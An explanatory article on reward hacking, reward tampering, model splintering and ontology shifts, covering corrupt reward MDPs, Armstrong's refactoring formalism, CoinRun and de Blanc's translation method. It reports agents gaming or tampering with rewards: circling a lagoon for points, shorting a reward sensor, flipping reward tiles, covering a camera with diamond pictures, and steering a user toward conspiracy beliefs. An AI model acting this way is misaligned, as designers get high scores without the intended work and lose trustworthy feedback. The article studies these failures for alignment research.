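# Ontology shifts, model splintering and whether an AI agent's true reward stays well defined

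## True reward, observed reward and the gap between them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in some environment, a reward process turns what happens there into a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it gets higher numbers. The number is meant to represent something the designers want, such as a clean house or a won race, but an agent can get high numbers without doing what they wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. They call it reward tampering when the agent gets high numbers by interfering with the reward process itself. Many accounts of these failures compare the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives, with the true reward, which expresses what the designers meant.

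Designers state the true reward in their own concepts, which belong to a particular picture of the world. In AI research, an ontology is the kinds of objects, properties and states that a world model uses to describe the world, and an ontology shift is a change in those kinds. A related term, model splintering, is when concepts that worked well in an old model stop fitting the situations a new one describes. After such a shift, there may be no settled way to apply the designers' words in some situations, and it is then doubtful whether the true reward is defined there.

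### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

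Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a gridworld, a small board of square cells. The agent walks around the board and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its task is to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a marked goal area, so the reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = (\text{diamonds in goal area}) - (\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

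The reward is 1 when the goal area contains one diamond and no rocks, and it drops to 0 if the agent pushes a rock in beside the diamond. The agent collects the reward at every time step, so a diamond that arrives at step 6 of 20 and stays there alone is worth 15 in total. A state is a complete description of the board, including the positions of the agent, rocks and diamonds. The formula assigns a reward to each of the finitely many states, and it is always clear what counts as a diamond.

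### The corrupt reward MDP

In a plain MDP, the agent receives exactly the reward that the reward function assigns. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) observe in *REALab* that the function then both evaluates how well the agent performs the task and supplies the feedback from which the agent learns. In practice, some physical process has to deliver the feedback, perhaps a program on a nearby computer or a person filling in a form, and that process can go wrong or the agent can influence it.

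Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each job its own function. Their corrupt reward MDP is a tuple

$$\langle S, A, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle,$$

in which $S$, $A$ and $T$ are as before and $\mathcal{R}$ is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. A dot marks true quantities and a hat marks observed ones. The true reward function $\dot{R}$ assigns a true reward to every state. The corruption function $C$ takes a state together with its true reward and returns what the agent will see there, so the observed reward is

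$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

Where the reward process works properly, $C_s$ leaves the true reward as it is. One of the paper's examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower state $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1, the maximum, whatever the robot has or hasn't cleaned. The gap in a state is the observed reward minus the true reward:

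$$\Delta(s) = \hat{R}(s) - \dot{R}(s).$$

The gap between observed and true reward can be large. In 2016 Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and the agent found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly. It scored highly but lost every race. In Everitt and colleagues' model of the game, observed and true reward are equal on most routes, but in the loop the observed reward is high and the true reward is 0.

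The observed reward in the lagoon is too high every time, so training steers the agent towards it. Reinforcement learning copes well enough with ordinary noise, where the reward is too high on one occasion and too low on the next, because the errors average out. The paper considers and rejects the assumption that the gap is always small, because all its opening examples violate it.

The same notation describes interference by the agent. In a second version of the rocks-and-diamonds board, from the 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues, the reward function is part of the board. Two tiles hold the weights for rocks and diamonds, each either −1 or +1, and stepping on a tile flips its weight. The intended weights are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both to +1 and then pushes everything into the goal area. With one diamond and one rock there, the observed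 reward is 2 and the true reward is 0, so the gap is 2. In a further version, the agent can cover part of its camera lens with small pictures of diamonds, and a reward function that counts diamonds in the camera's view also counts the pictures.

### Tampering as an outcome

These examples suggest a definition of tampering that looks only at results. Take the gap that the agent's behaviour produces and compare it with the gap that would have arisen anyway. For the agent's policy $\pi$ and some baseline policy $\pi_0$, the agent tampers if

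$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \Delta(s_t)\Big] > \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\sum_t \Delta(s_t)\Big].$$

This outcome definition identifies tampering by the gap an agent's actions produce. It includes a baseline because a faulty sensor or an incorrectly set up reward function can produce a gap whatever the agent does.

Kumar and colleagues come close to this in practice with REALab, a platform for 3D simulations in which feedback exists only as physical objects. For instance, the current reward might be the distance between two blocks, so an agent that pushes a block changes its own reward. The simulator can compare the value written to the blocks with the value later read off them, and the discrepancy measures the corruption. To judge whether an agent design has an incentive to tamper, Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing both this discrepancy and task performance with those of a baseline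 agent.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) ran the experiments in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, with apples as the intended source of reward. An agent trained on plain rewards ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them off. An agent trained to imitate a demonstrator gathered apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent, which chose each action by a supervisor's estimate of its long-run value, also gathered apples, but picked up a block once it happened to be next to one. Uesato and colleagues describe tampering actions as the outcome definition does, as actions with higher observed feedback but lower true feedback.

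The definition is broad. Kumar and colleagues admit that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep its feedback mechanism working. The definition also covers the boat, which exploited a badly chosen scoring rule without touching the scoring program. Many researchers would class that as gaming, not tampering, though the distinction is hard to maintain. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into flawed reward signals and under-constrained environments, but concedes that the boundary is fuzzy because the rules and the environment jointly specify the task. The 2021 paper excludes gaming and defines tampering by the conditions an agent breaks, without measuring a gap.

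### The premise that every state has a true reward

The gap between true and observed reward is defined only where a true reward exists. The corrupt reward MDP defines the true reward $\dot{R}$ as a function on all of $S$, so every state has a true reward and therefore a gap. The pessimistic results in the 2017 paper keep this premise. For example, its no-free-lunch theorem is about whether an agent can learn $\dot{R}$, and assumes that $\dot{R}$ exists.

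Experimenters can build a well-defined true reward into a simulator. In REALab, the true reward is a function of the simulator's internal state, and the programmer determines what counts as an apple. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses a task in which the gap between true and observed reward is specified in advance, so it's possible to measure exactly how a remedy changes that gap. Outside a simulator, nobody can define the true reward this way. When Kumar and colleagues apply their model to an automated personal assistant, they take the true reward to be the user's satisfaction according to "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". This identifies the quantity they want but doesn't establish that the user's idealized preferences rank every situation the assistant could bring about.

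Even in the boat race, the true reward is less clearly defined than it looks in the diagram. Everitt and colleagues remark that it may be a function of the boat's final position or of the time it takes to complete the race, depending on the designers' intentions. A boat that comes third in a fast race does better on time than the winner of a slow one, but worse on position. A boat that circles the lagoon forever seems to do badly either way, but it has no finishing time, so finishing time alone doesn't determine its reward. Somebody has to add the convention that the loop gets 0, which is sensible and which probably no designer would dispute.

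### Two readings of "state"

How far the premise holds depends on what a state is, and the 2021 paper gives two answers. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state may be the position of dirt and obstacles in the house. For an agent that acts in the wider world, the paper suggests using the state of the entire universe, as understood in physics.

Suppose first that a state is an item in the designers' model. The true reward is then defined for every state, because the designers listed the states with the reward in mind. But the list omits whatever they did not foresee. A model of a board with rocks and diamonds, for example, has no state for a diamond still embedded in a rock, or for one ground to dust. If a real robot comes across an embedded diamond, no state in the model corresponds to it, so $\dot{R}$ assigns it no value.

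Suppose instead that a state is a state of the physical universe. The embedded diamond and the dust are both arrangements of atoms, so $S$ includes both, along with every other situation. But the reward formula counts diamonds, and a list of particles and their positions does not include a count of diamonds. Someone must specify which physical states contain one. Let $\varphi$ be the rule that turns a physical state $x$ into a board. The true reward of $x$ is then $\dot{R}(\varphi(x))$, which is defined only where $\varphi$ is. For a diamond lodged in a rock in the goal area, one version of $\varphi$ gives a board with a diamond and no rock, for a reward of +1. Another gives a board with only a rock, for −1, and a third gives a board with one of each, for 0. The designers never chose between these versions because no board they drew had such an object on it.

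Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent which puts a picture in front of its camera has not changed how the camera relates to the full physical state, because the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. To count this as tampering, they have to describe the observation by its relation to "task-relevant features" of the state, such as the diamonds in the goal area. Those features come from the designers' concept of the task, and a physical description alone doesn't pick them out.

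So the move to physics does not rescue the premise. It transfers the missing piece from the set of states to the rule $\varphi$.

### Unknown, changing and undefined

A true reward that is undefined in some state is easy to confuse with one that is unknown or one that changes over time.

An unknown true reward still has a value in every state, but the agent lacks the evidence to determine it. A small example in the 2017 paper has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent observes 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and knows that at most one state is corrupt. Three true rewards remain possible: 0 and 1, 0 and 0, or 1 and 1. If the agent could also observe each state's reward from the other state, and saw the same numbers again, it could conclude that 0 and 1 is right. Bayesian approaches, which Kumar and colleagues compare with their own, also treat the true reward as a hidden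 variable and the feedback as evidence about it. A Bayesian agent may be very unsure which reward function is true, but every function it considers assigns a number to every state.

When the true reward changes, rewards are still defined everywhere, but there is more than one set of them. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add to the MDP a parameter $\theta$ for the person's cognitive state, with a separate reward function $R_\theta$ for each value of $\theta$. In their example, a system can expose a user named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but would rate it at +100 if he became a conspiracy theorist. No policy is best by both ratings, and over any horizon longer than two steps, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he makes them will convert him. They compare eight ways of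 deciding which ratings should count, and find that all of them either encourage questionable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise holds that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which evolving preferences should count, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the issue from a single user to whole populations. These problems are unsolved, but both of Bob's reward functions still assign a number to showing him the conspiracy theory, and the dispute is over which number to use.

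Now go back to the diamond lodged in the rock. Give the agent complete knowledge of the physics, and of everything the designers said, meant and decided. Nothing relevant is unknown any more. Hold the designers' preferences fixed, and nothing changes either. If none of what they said, meant or decided bears on embedded diamonds, it is still open whether this one counts as +1, −1 or 0. That is an undefined true reward, and it is the trouble that an ontology shift brings. (Perhaps the designers' concept of a diamond settled the case without their noticing. That would take an argument about how concepts get their application, and more data from the reward process would not provide one.)

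The reward process will still output some number for the embedded diamond. If it outputs 1, the gap is 1 minus an undefined true reward. The outcome definition sums gaps over time, so one state with an undefined true reward leaves the total for the whole route undefined, and the definition can't be used to compare the agent with its baseline.

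## How a more detailed world model splits a reward

The diamond lodged in a rock had no settled reward because the designers' model contained no such object. A reward can also become unclear when a world model becomes more detailed. Stuart Armstrong, formerly a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described this problem in 2020 and called it model splintering. He starts with a reward that is clear in an old model and works out what can happen to it in a more detailed one.

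### Models and refinements

Armstrong wanted a definition of "model" that would cover an MDP, Newtonian mechanics and a gas law alike. In all of these, knowing some facts lets you predict others. He therefore describes a model by three things:

$$M = \{F, E, Q\}.$$

$F$ is a set of features, such as the pressure in a room or the momentum of a particle. $E$ is a set of environments, the combinations of feature values where the model is meant to hold. For Newtonian mechanics, $E$ excludes extreme speeds and energies. $Q$ is a probability distribution that connects the features, so $Q(E_1 \mid E_2)$ is the probability that a situation belongs to $E_1$ given that it belongs to $E_2$. In a model of an ideal gas, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, and $Q$ encodes the gas law.

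Features get their meaning only from how $Q$ relates them to everything else. Temperature and the frequency of light, for example, are both formally sets of positive numbers, and they differ only in these relations. A designer who attaches a reward to a feature therefore relies on those relations staying the same.

A refinement of $M$ is a new model $M^* = \{F^*, E^*, Q^*\}$ that covers at least the same situations and is better by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. To compare the models, Armstrong uses a map $q$ from the finer model to the coarser one:

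$$q : E^*_0 \to E, \qquad E^*_0 \subseteq E^*.$$

Every situation in the old model must be the image of one or more situations in the new model. The rule $\varphi$ that turned a physical state into a board of rocks and diamonds was a map of this kind.

For example, the van der Waals equation improves on the ideal gas law by adding a feature, the volume that one mole of the gas's own molecules takes up. The map $q$ simply forgets that number. The old model has a single situation called "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure". In the new one there is a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on, and $q$ sends all of them to the same old situation. To check that the new model really is an improvement, group its situations as the old model would and compare the predictions:

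$$Q^*_0(E_1 \mid E_2) = Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1) \mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big).$$

Here $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of new situations that $q$ maps into $E_1$. The new model counts as a refinement of the old one if $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$.

The map $q$ only has to be defined on $E^*_0$, which may be smaller than $E^*$. The new model can describe situations that have no counterpart in the old one, and these are where a reward can split.

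### Rubes, bleggs and one odd cube

Let $R$ be a reward on the old model. A refactoring of $R$ is a reward $R^*$ on the new model that satisfies

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*)) \quad \text{for every } e^* \in E^*_0.$$

The condition requires $R^*$ to give a new situation the same reward as its old counterpart, but a situation with no counterpart can have any reward.

Armstrong illustrates this with an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which has two kinds of object. Bleggs are blue, furred eggs that glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that stay dark and contain palladium. The old model has two features, colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. With 10 rubes and 20 bleggs, the reward is 10.

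Now refine the model by adding shape and glow. Counting smooth objects also gives 10, as does counting cubes or counting objects that stay dark. So does any weighted sum of the four counts, as long as the weights add up to one:

$$R^* = \alpha R_{\text{red}} + \beta R_{\text{smooth}} + \gamma R_{\text{cube}} + \delta R_{\text{dark}}, \qquad \alpha + \beta + \gamma + \delta = 1.$$

The weights can even be negative. In one of Armstrong's examples, they are 1 for cubes, ½ for smoothness, ½ for darkness and −1 for redness. A rube still earns 1 + ½ + ½ − 1 = 1 and a blegg still earns 0. This reward works even if the agent can see only an object's colour. When the agent sees red, $Q$ predicts a smooth, dark cube, so the agent still estimates the reward as 1.

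A red, furred, dark cube is a rube in everything except texture, so it earns every weight except $\beta$, for a total reward of $1 - \beta$.

| What the reward counts | Rube | Blegg | Red, furred, dark cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redness only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smoothness only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All four features, a quarter each | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Armstrong's weights, with −1 for redness | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

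$\beta$ can be any number if the other weights compensate, so the training objects place no limit on the value of the furred cube. With $\beta = 3$, the cube is worth −2. Even one such object among a billion rubes and a trillion bleggs makes the refactorings disagree, and this disagreement is reward splintering. If a colour sensor supplies the observed reward, it gives 1 for the furred cube. The gap between the observed and true rewards is then 0 if the true reward depends on colour and 1 if it depends on texture.

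### Detail that leaves a reward intact

A more detailed model does not always splinter a reward. The four-feature model didn't as long as every object was a proper rube or a proper blegg. It could describe a furred rube but gave it probability zero, so the choice of weighting did not affect the reward for anything that could happen.

Splitting an old feature can be just as harmless, because a reward splinters only when features that used to occur together can occur separately. Suppose the agent learns to see four colours instead of two: red, reddish-purple, bluish-purple and blue. If all rubes are red or reddish-purple and all bleggs are blue or bluish-purple, the old count of red objects becomes the count of red and reddish-purple objects. Counting smooth objects or counting cubes still gives the same total.

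The same thing can happen with a reward that people might actually use. In another of Armstrong's examples, an AI talks to people one at a time, and each person then clicks a button to say whether they are happy or disappointed with the conversation. A "happy" click earns a reward of 1. Suppose the AI begins to track whether people arrive in a good mood. This helps it predict the clicks but gives it no reason to doubt that the reward is for clicks. Suppose it then starts to track smiles too, and finds that nearly everyone in the training data who smiled also clicked "happy". The reward may have been for clicks or for smiles, but this makes little difference until a smiling person leaves without clicking or a bored person clicks at random.

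A reward can also splinter when two of its parts never appear together in the training data. Armstrong imagines an AI that is both a police officer and a social worker. In its training data, some cases call for a happy client and others for enforcing the law, but none involves both, so the data don't determine what the AI should do when enforcing the law makes someone unhappy. If the AI later learns a feature for its programmers' approval, it could treat happy clients and enforced laws as two things they approve of, and infer a broader reward that covers the conflict.

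An agent's own actions can separate features too. If an agent cannot influence legislation, "enforce the law" needs only one feature. A powerful agent might be able to change the law, and the reward would then need separate features for what the law requires and whether anyone enforces it. This is close to reward tampering, since the agent could improve its record of enforcement by making the law easier to enforce.

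### Why the refactorings have to be natural

Under the definition so far, rewards splinter far too easily. Suppose the new object is an ordinary rube, including its palladium. One refactoring counts all red objects, and another counts all red objects except this one. Both match the old reward wherever it applied, but they differ on the new rube. By this reasoning, an exact copy of a training object would splinter the reward, and so would continuing training for a few more seconds.

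Philosophers call this the problem of "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green if observed before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. Nobody concludes that emeralds observed after that date will be blue, but it's surprisingly hard to say what rules that out.

Armstrong rules out such cases by considering only natural refactorings, which must be close to the old reward wherever it applied and simple to define from the new model's features. The refinement splinters the reward if two natural refactorings differ by more than some tolerance. His technical write-up uses a slightly wider condition, under which a refinement splinters a reward unless there is exactly one natural refactoring, so a reward with no natural refactoring also counts as splintered.

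Armstrong acknowledges that his account depends heavily on what "simple" means. He suggests that it might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the reward, but doesn't commit to this. He also leaves open how large a disagreement has to be, and suggests that it would be better to speak of degrees of naturalness and splintering. The choice of features matters too, because a reward that is simple in terms of one set of features can be complicated in terms of another. Armstrong gives the example of a model that could record either an object's temperature or how far that temperature is from a standard one.

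Sometimes the unnatural refactoring is the right one. One reader of Armstrong's proposal imagined a factory whose manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, even though the definition excludes rules like "all rubes except that one". The exception makes sense because of the display's purpose, which is unrelated to the objects' colour, shape or texture.

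Daniel Filan raised the same point in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). The blockchain that records Bitcoin transactions keeps growing, so the world is always entering a new situation, and any preference could in principle reverse when the chain reaches a certain length. Filan asked whether models are therefore splintering all the time. Armstrong agreed that they are, but said the number of useful and acceptable extensions does not keep growing.

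Filan then asked how an algorithm would recognise the acceptable ones. Armstrong answered that a preference that flips for no reason is more complicated than one that stays the same, though he did not want to rely too much on complexity. He also suggested averaging over the candidates, so that one on which you suddenly value human life negatively would cancel against one on which you suddenly value it twice as much. (These would not cancel exactly, because the average of $-X$ and $2X$ is $X/2$. The second candidate would have to triple the value to bring the average back to $X$.) Filan replied that this amounts to having a prior over concepts, which ranks how plausible each one is before any evidence. Armstrong's best source for such a prior was people themselves. Their values don't generally flip like this, and most people would say no if you asked whether they wanted their values to flip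 when the blockchain grows.

That answer is sensible, but if human values help determine which refactorings are natural, nobody can tell from the two models alone whether a reward has splintered. Someone also has to judge which differences matter, and the reward was supposed to express those judgements.

Armstrong told AXRP that he had built the formalism partly to reassure himself that any change of ontology could be written down in one framework, and that he did not know whether it was useful for anything except thinking. In his slides on the framework, he also lists among its weaknesses that transitions between models are "not so easy to understand".

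### Putting a number on the disagreement

In follow-up work, Armstrong proposes a measure of how badly a reward has splintered. Each candidate reward $r$ gets a weight

$$f(r) = e^{-d(r,R) - c(r)},$$

where $d(r,R)$ is how far $r$ departs from the rewards $R$ given in training and $c(r)$ is how complicated it is. Let $m(r)$ be the most reward that the agent can expect if it maximises $r$. The measure is

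$$\sum_r f(r)\,m(r) \;-\; m\Big(\sum_r f(r)\,r\Big).$$

The left-hand term adds up what the agent could get by pursuing each candidate separately. The right-hand term is what it can get by pursuing a weighted mixture of them all.

For example, one candidate might count red objects and another smooth ones, each with a weight of ½. The agent can make only one object, either a red, furred cube or a blue, smooth one. Each candidate can reach 1 on its own, so the left-hand term is 1. Both objects are worth ½ under the mixture, so the right-hand term is ½ and the measure is ½.

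If the agent can also make an ordinary rube, the measure drops to 0, because the rube is worth 1 under both candidates and under the mixture. But the candidates still disagree about the furred cube. The measure shows how much the disagreement matters to an agent with these particular options, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that every situation has a settled reward. The old difficulty also remains, because somebody has to choose the complexity measure $c(r)$.

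### Going back to the training model

World models usually change in several steps, and Armstrong shows that checking each step for splintering isn't enough. A refactoring of a refactoring is always a refactoring of the original reward, but it may not be a natural one, even if each step was natural.

Suppose that in training all red objects are cubes and all blue objects are eggs. The agent's model has only one feature, colour, and its reward counts red objects. The agent then moves to a place where there are also red eggs and blue cubes. Its model still has no feature for shape, so the only natural way to extend the reward is to keep counting red objects. Later the agent acquires a feature for shape. Its reward already depends on colour in a world where colour and shape vary independently, so the natural extension is again to count red objects, and the reward doesn't splinter at either step.

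If the agent instead compares its final model directly with the training model, there are two natural refactorings, one in which the training reward counted red objects and one in which it counted cubes. The intermediate model could not represent the second, so colour was selected by default, although nobody had decided that colour was what mattered. Checking each step in turn would never reveal this choice.

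For this reason, Armstrong wants an agent to check for splintering relative to the model of its training environment, even if it has refactored that model since. This can reveal features that neither the agent nor its supervisor noticed during training. For instance, the agent might learn only later that objects contain metals. If all the training rubes contained palladium and many rubes elsewhere contain vanadium, the training reward has splintered over metal content, which nobody was tracking. The agent can discover this only if it can still determine what the training objects were made of, so someone has to keep the objects or a good enough record of them.

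### World features and detector readings

The same method applies to wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. Armstrong gives the agent detectors for five features of the objects and a model with ten features, five for the objects themselves and five for what the detectors report. The two sets coincide in training, so the agent may well learn to maximise its detectors' readings when the designers wanted rubes.

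Once the agent's model includes situations in which a detector can be wrong, the reward splinters into two natural refactorings, one that counts red objects and one that counts readings of "red". The agent can treat this split as a sign that wireheading is possible, and then ask for more information or follow a built-in rule against wireheading. The camera covered with pictures of diamonds is an example. Counting diamonds in the goal area and counting diamonds in view give the same answer while the lens is clear, but different answers once the pictures cover it.

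The agent can find both candidates without knowing which is right. If anything, the detector's readings fit the training data better than the actual colour does. If a sensor misread one blegg as red during training and the agent was rewarded for it, then of the two, only the readings explain that reward. As Armstrong told AXRP, wireheading is always the best explanation of the training data, because it fits them perfectly.

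Armstrong hopes that the better candidate won't be far behind. An AI trained on videos of happy people could conclude that it should fill the universe with such videos. But an AI with a good world model would also have a concept of actual people who are sometimes happy, and that concept fits the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. Armstrong said he strongly believed this but had not proven it. He gave about a 40% chance that someone could find a formula that defines wireheading well enough to exclude it directly.

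### New inputs and new features

One reader objected that Armstrong had conflated going out of distribution, where a system meets inputs unlike those it was trained on, with model splintering, where a learning system refines its own model. For example, a program trained to sort small colour photographs into cats and dogs, using only black cats and white dogs, learns to go by colour and labels a white cat as a dog. The white cat is out of distribution, but the program's features are still the same pixels, and it has not refined its model. The reader added that in most neural networks the set of features never changes, because learning changes only the numbers that connect them.

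Armstrong asked why it mattered whether the problem was unfamiliar inputs or harmful changes to the system's features, since a remedy for one might well work for the other. The reader answered that the difference matters for prevention. You can keep a system away from unfamiliar inputs by managing its surroundings or teaching it to notice when they change, but preventing harmful changes to its features means restricting how it may update its own model. They agreed that the options are much the same once the damage is done. Armstrong was mainly interested in what an agent could do for itself at that point without anyone switching it off.

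In Armstrong's formalism, a model that keeps its features but covers more environments also counts as a refinement, and a reward can splinter in that case too. On the AXRP podcast, he described a continuum from changes of ontology to the question of whether a car painted a new colour is still a car.

The reader also suggested preventing reward splintering altogether by defining the reward only on features that every later model has to keep, namely the agent's sensor readings and motor commands. This keeps the reward defined whatever else the agent learns. But the agent could then increase its reward by covering its camera with pictures of diamonds, because the reward would not distinguish real diamonds from pictures of them.

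A more important distinction for the true reward is whether it is undefined or only unknown to the program. The people who trained the photo sorter know that a white cat is a cat, so they could fix the problem with more labels. The reward for the diamond lodged in the rock is undefined, so the designers have no label to give. Armstrong recognises both situations, and thinks that some questions about happiness in strange circumstances are of the second kind. His test for splintering doesn't distinguish the two cases, because in both the training data allow two natural refactorings that disagree.

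### HappyFaces and CoinRun

Armstrong later worked at the company Aligned AI on what he calls concept extrapolation, extending a concept sensibly from an old model to a new one. In 2022 the company published HappyFaces, a set of test images that each show a face with a word written on it. In the labelled images, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". A further, unlabelled set contains all four combinations of face and word. A validation set contains the four combinations in equal numbers, so a program that has learned only to read the words will be right about the expression half the time.

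The task is to notice that the labels could refer to the expression or to the word, and to produce a classifier for each. Armstrong described it on the AXRP podcast as a toy version of wireheading. If an AI is rewarded for "happy" images and can write on them, it can put "HAPPY" on an unsmiling face.

An earlier exercise with handwritten digits showed how much depends on the unlabelled images. It used pictures of one digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". A person sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use hundreds, because any curve of either digit is enough to tell the classes apart. The useful division is between top and bottom if the unlabelled pictures include a zero above a one, but between left and right if they mix the left and right halves of digits. So the labels alone don't determine how a concept might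 split, and whoever chooses the unlabelled pictures strongly influences which candidates a program finds.

The company's method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), is proprietary, but researchers have published related methods. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) mentions one called DivDis, which trains a single network with several outputs. All the outputs have to fit the labelled data, but the training penalises them for carrying the same information on the unlabelled data, which pushes them towards different interpretations of the labels.

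CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, avoids lava and monsters, and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced it as a test of what an agent has learned to pursue. In training, the coin is always at the far right. When the coin is somewhere else, the trained agent still runs to the far right and usually ignores the coin. The two natural readings of the reward are "get the coin" and "go right", and both fit the training levels equally well.

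Armstrong and colleagues trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels, then tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random positions. They compared it with a baseline that moves or jumps to the right at random. Their ACE agent also recorded the first 50 time steps of play in each of 50 test levels, without receiving any reward, and used the images to construct two candidate rewards, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". A "prudent" version maximised the average of the two. For the full version, a person looked at one image typical of each candidate and chose the correct candidate, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 time steps.

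| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent with one human choice | 71.70% |

The full ACE agent beat the baseline by just over 16 percentage points. The standard agent beat it by less than four, which may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin.

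The result is encouraging, but *CoinRun* overstates it. The abstract claims that the agent uses no new reward information in the new environment. That is true of the prudent version, but the best score depends on a person choosing the right reward. This choice adds only one bit of information, but the training data didn't contain it. Even with it, the agent missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the score doesn't show whether it failed to pursue the coin or died on the way to it. Since ACE is proprietary, other researchers can't easily check how much of the improvement depends on details of the method.

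When designers know which features might stop occurring together, a simpler remedy is to vary them during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels. That small variation was enough to make the agent go after coins wherever they appeared in the test levels. ACE is more useful when nobody thought to vary the coin's position, provided the agent later encounters levels where it does vary.

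Armstrong thinks finding the right candidate reward is harder than choosing it. He told AXRP that most of the problem is already solved if an AI is hesitating between videos of happy people and actual happy people. In CoinRun, the person who made the choice knew what the game was about, so they could recognise the right candidate once the agent had found it. CoinRun therefore tests whether an agent can recover a true reward that was defined all along.

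More recently, interpretability researchers have also tried to detect missing distinctions, without starting from a reward. They compare human-labelled concepts with the representations that a large pretrained model forms without those labels. An unlabelled concept can make the relations among the labelled ones inconsistent, however those concepts are arranged. Such a contradiction would show designers that their vocabulary lacks a distinction, but they would still have to decide what that distinction means for the reward.

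## How replacing a world model removes the terms of a reward

In the examples so far, the new model kept the old features, so an agent could still count red objects. But when a model is replaced, the old kinds no longer appear in the new one. A reward stated in terms of those kinds then has nothing to refer to, even in ordinary situations.

### Goals stated in atoms

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the goal does too. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent has to translate its goal into the new model before it can plan. Physicists have a quantum definition of temperature, so a person could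 rewrite this goal, but the agent would need a general rule for rewriting goals.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an undated article from an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a similar example of a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the machine's makers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In the machine's model, a carbon atom is a basic object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Its utility function, which scores outcomes much as a reward function does, counts the type-6 objects whose list contains exactly four other type-6 objects. Then the machine learns about protons, neutrons and electrons. Its new model has no type-6 objects, so the old count is zero whatever the machine does.

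Common sense suggests that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along. The utility rebinding problem, as Arbital calls it, is to find a rule for making such corrections. Any correction also affects how new cases are classified. A carbon-14 atom has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. Defining carbon as "six protons" includes it, while "six protons and six neutrons" excludes it. The makers had never heard of neutrons, so they didn't choose between these definitions. The reward can therefore splinter as well once someone reconnects the old term to the new model.

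An agent can replace its world model without a scientific revolution. A realistic agent would describe the world at several levels, such as wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered new physics.

### De Blanc's translation

According to Arbital, there was no known candidate formula for rebinding when its article was written. De Blanc's method is arguably one, though only for very small models. In these models, the world is in one of finitely many hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the state changes and the agent gets a sensor reading. A matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another after action $x$, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ can have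 entirely different states, but they must have the same actions and sensor readings.

The utility function $U$ gives a number to every old state. To extend it, de Blanc constructs a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The map is stochastic, which means that it can spread a new state over several old ones in proportions that add up to one. A new state $y$ then gets the weighted average

$$U'(y) = \sum_x \phi_{xy}\,U(x).$$

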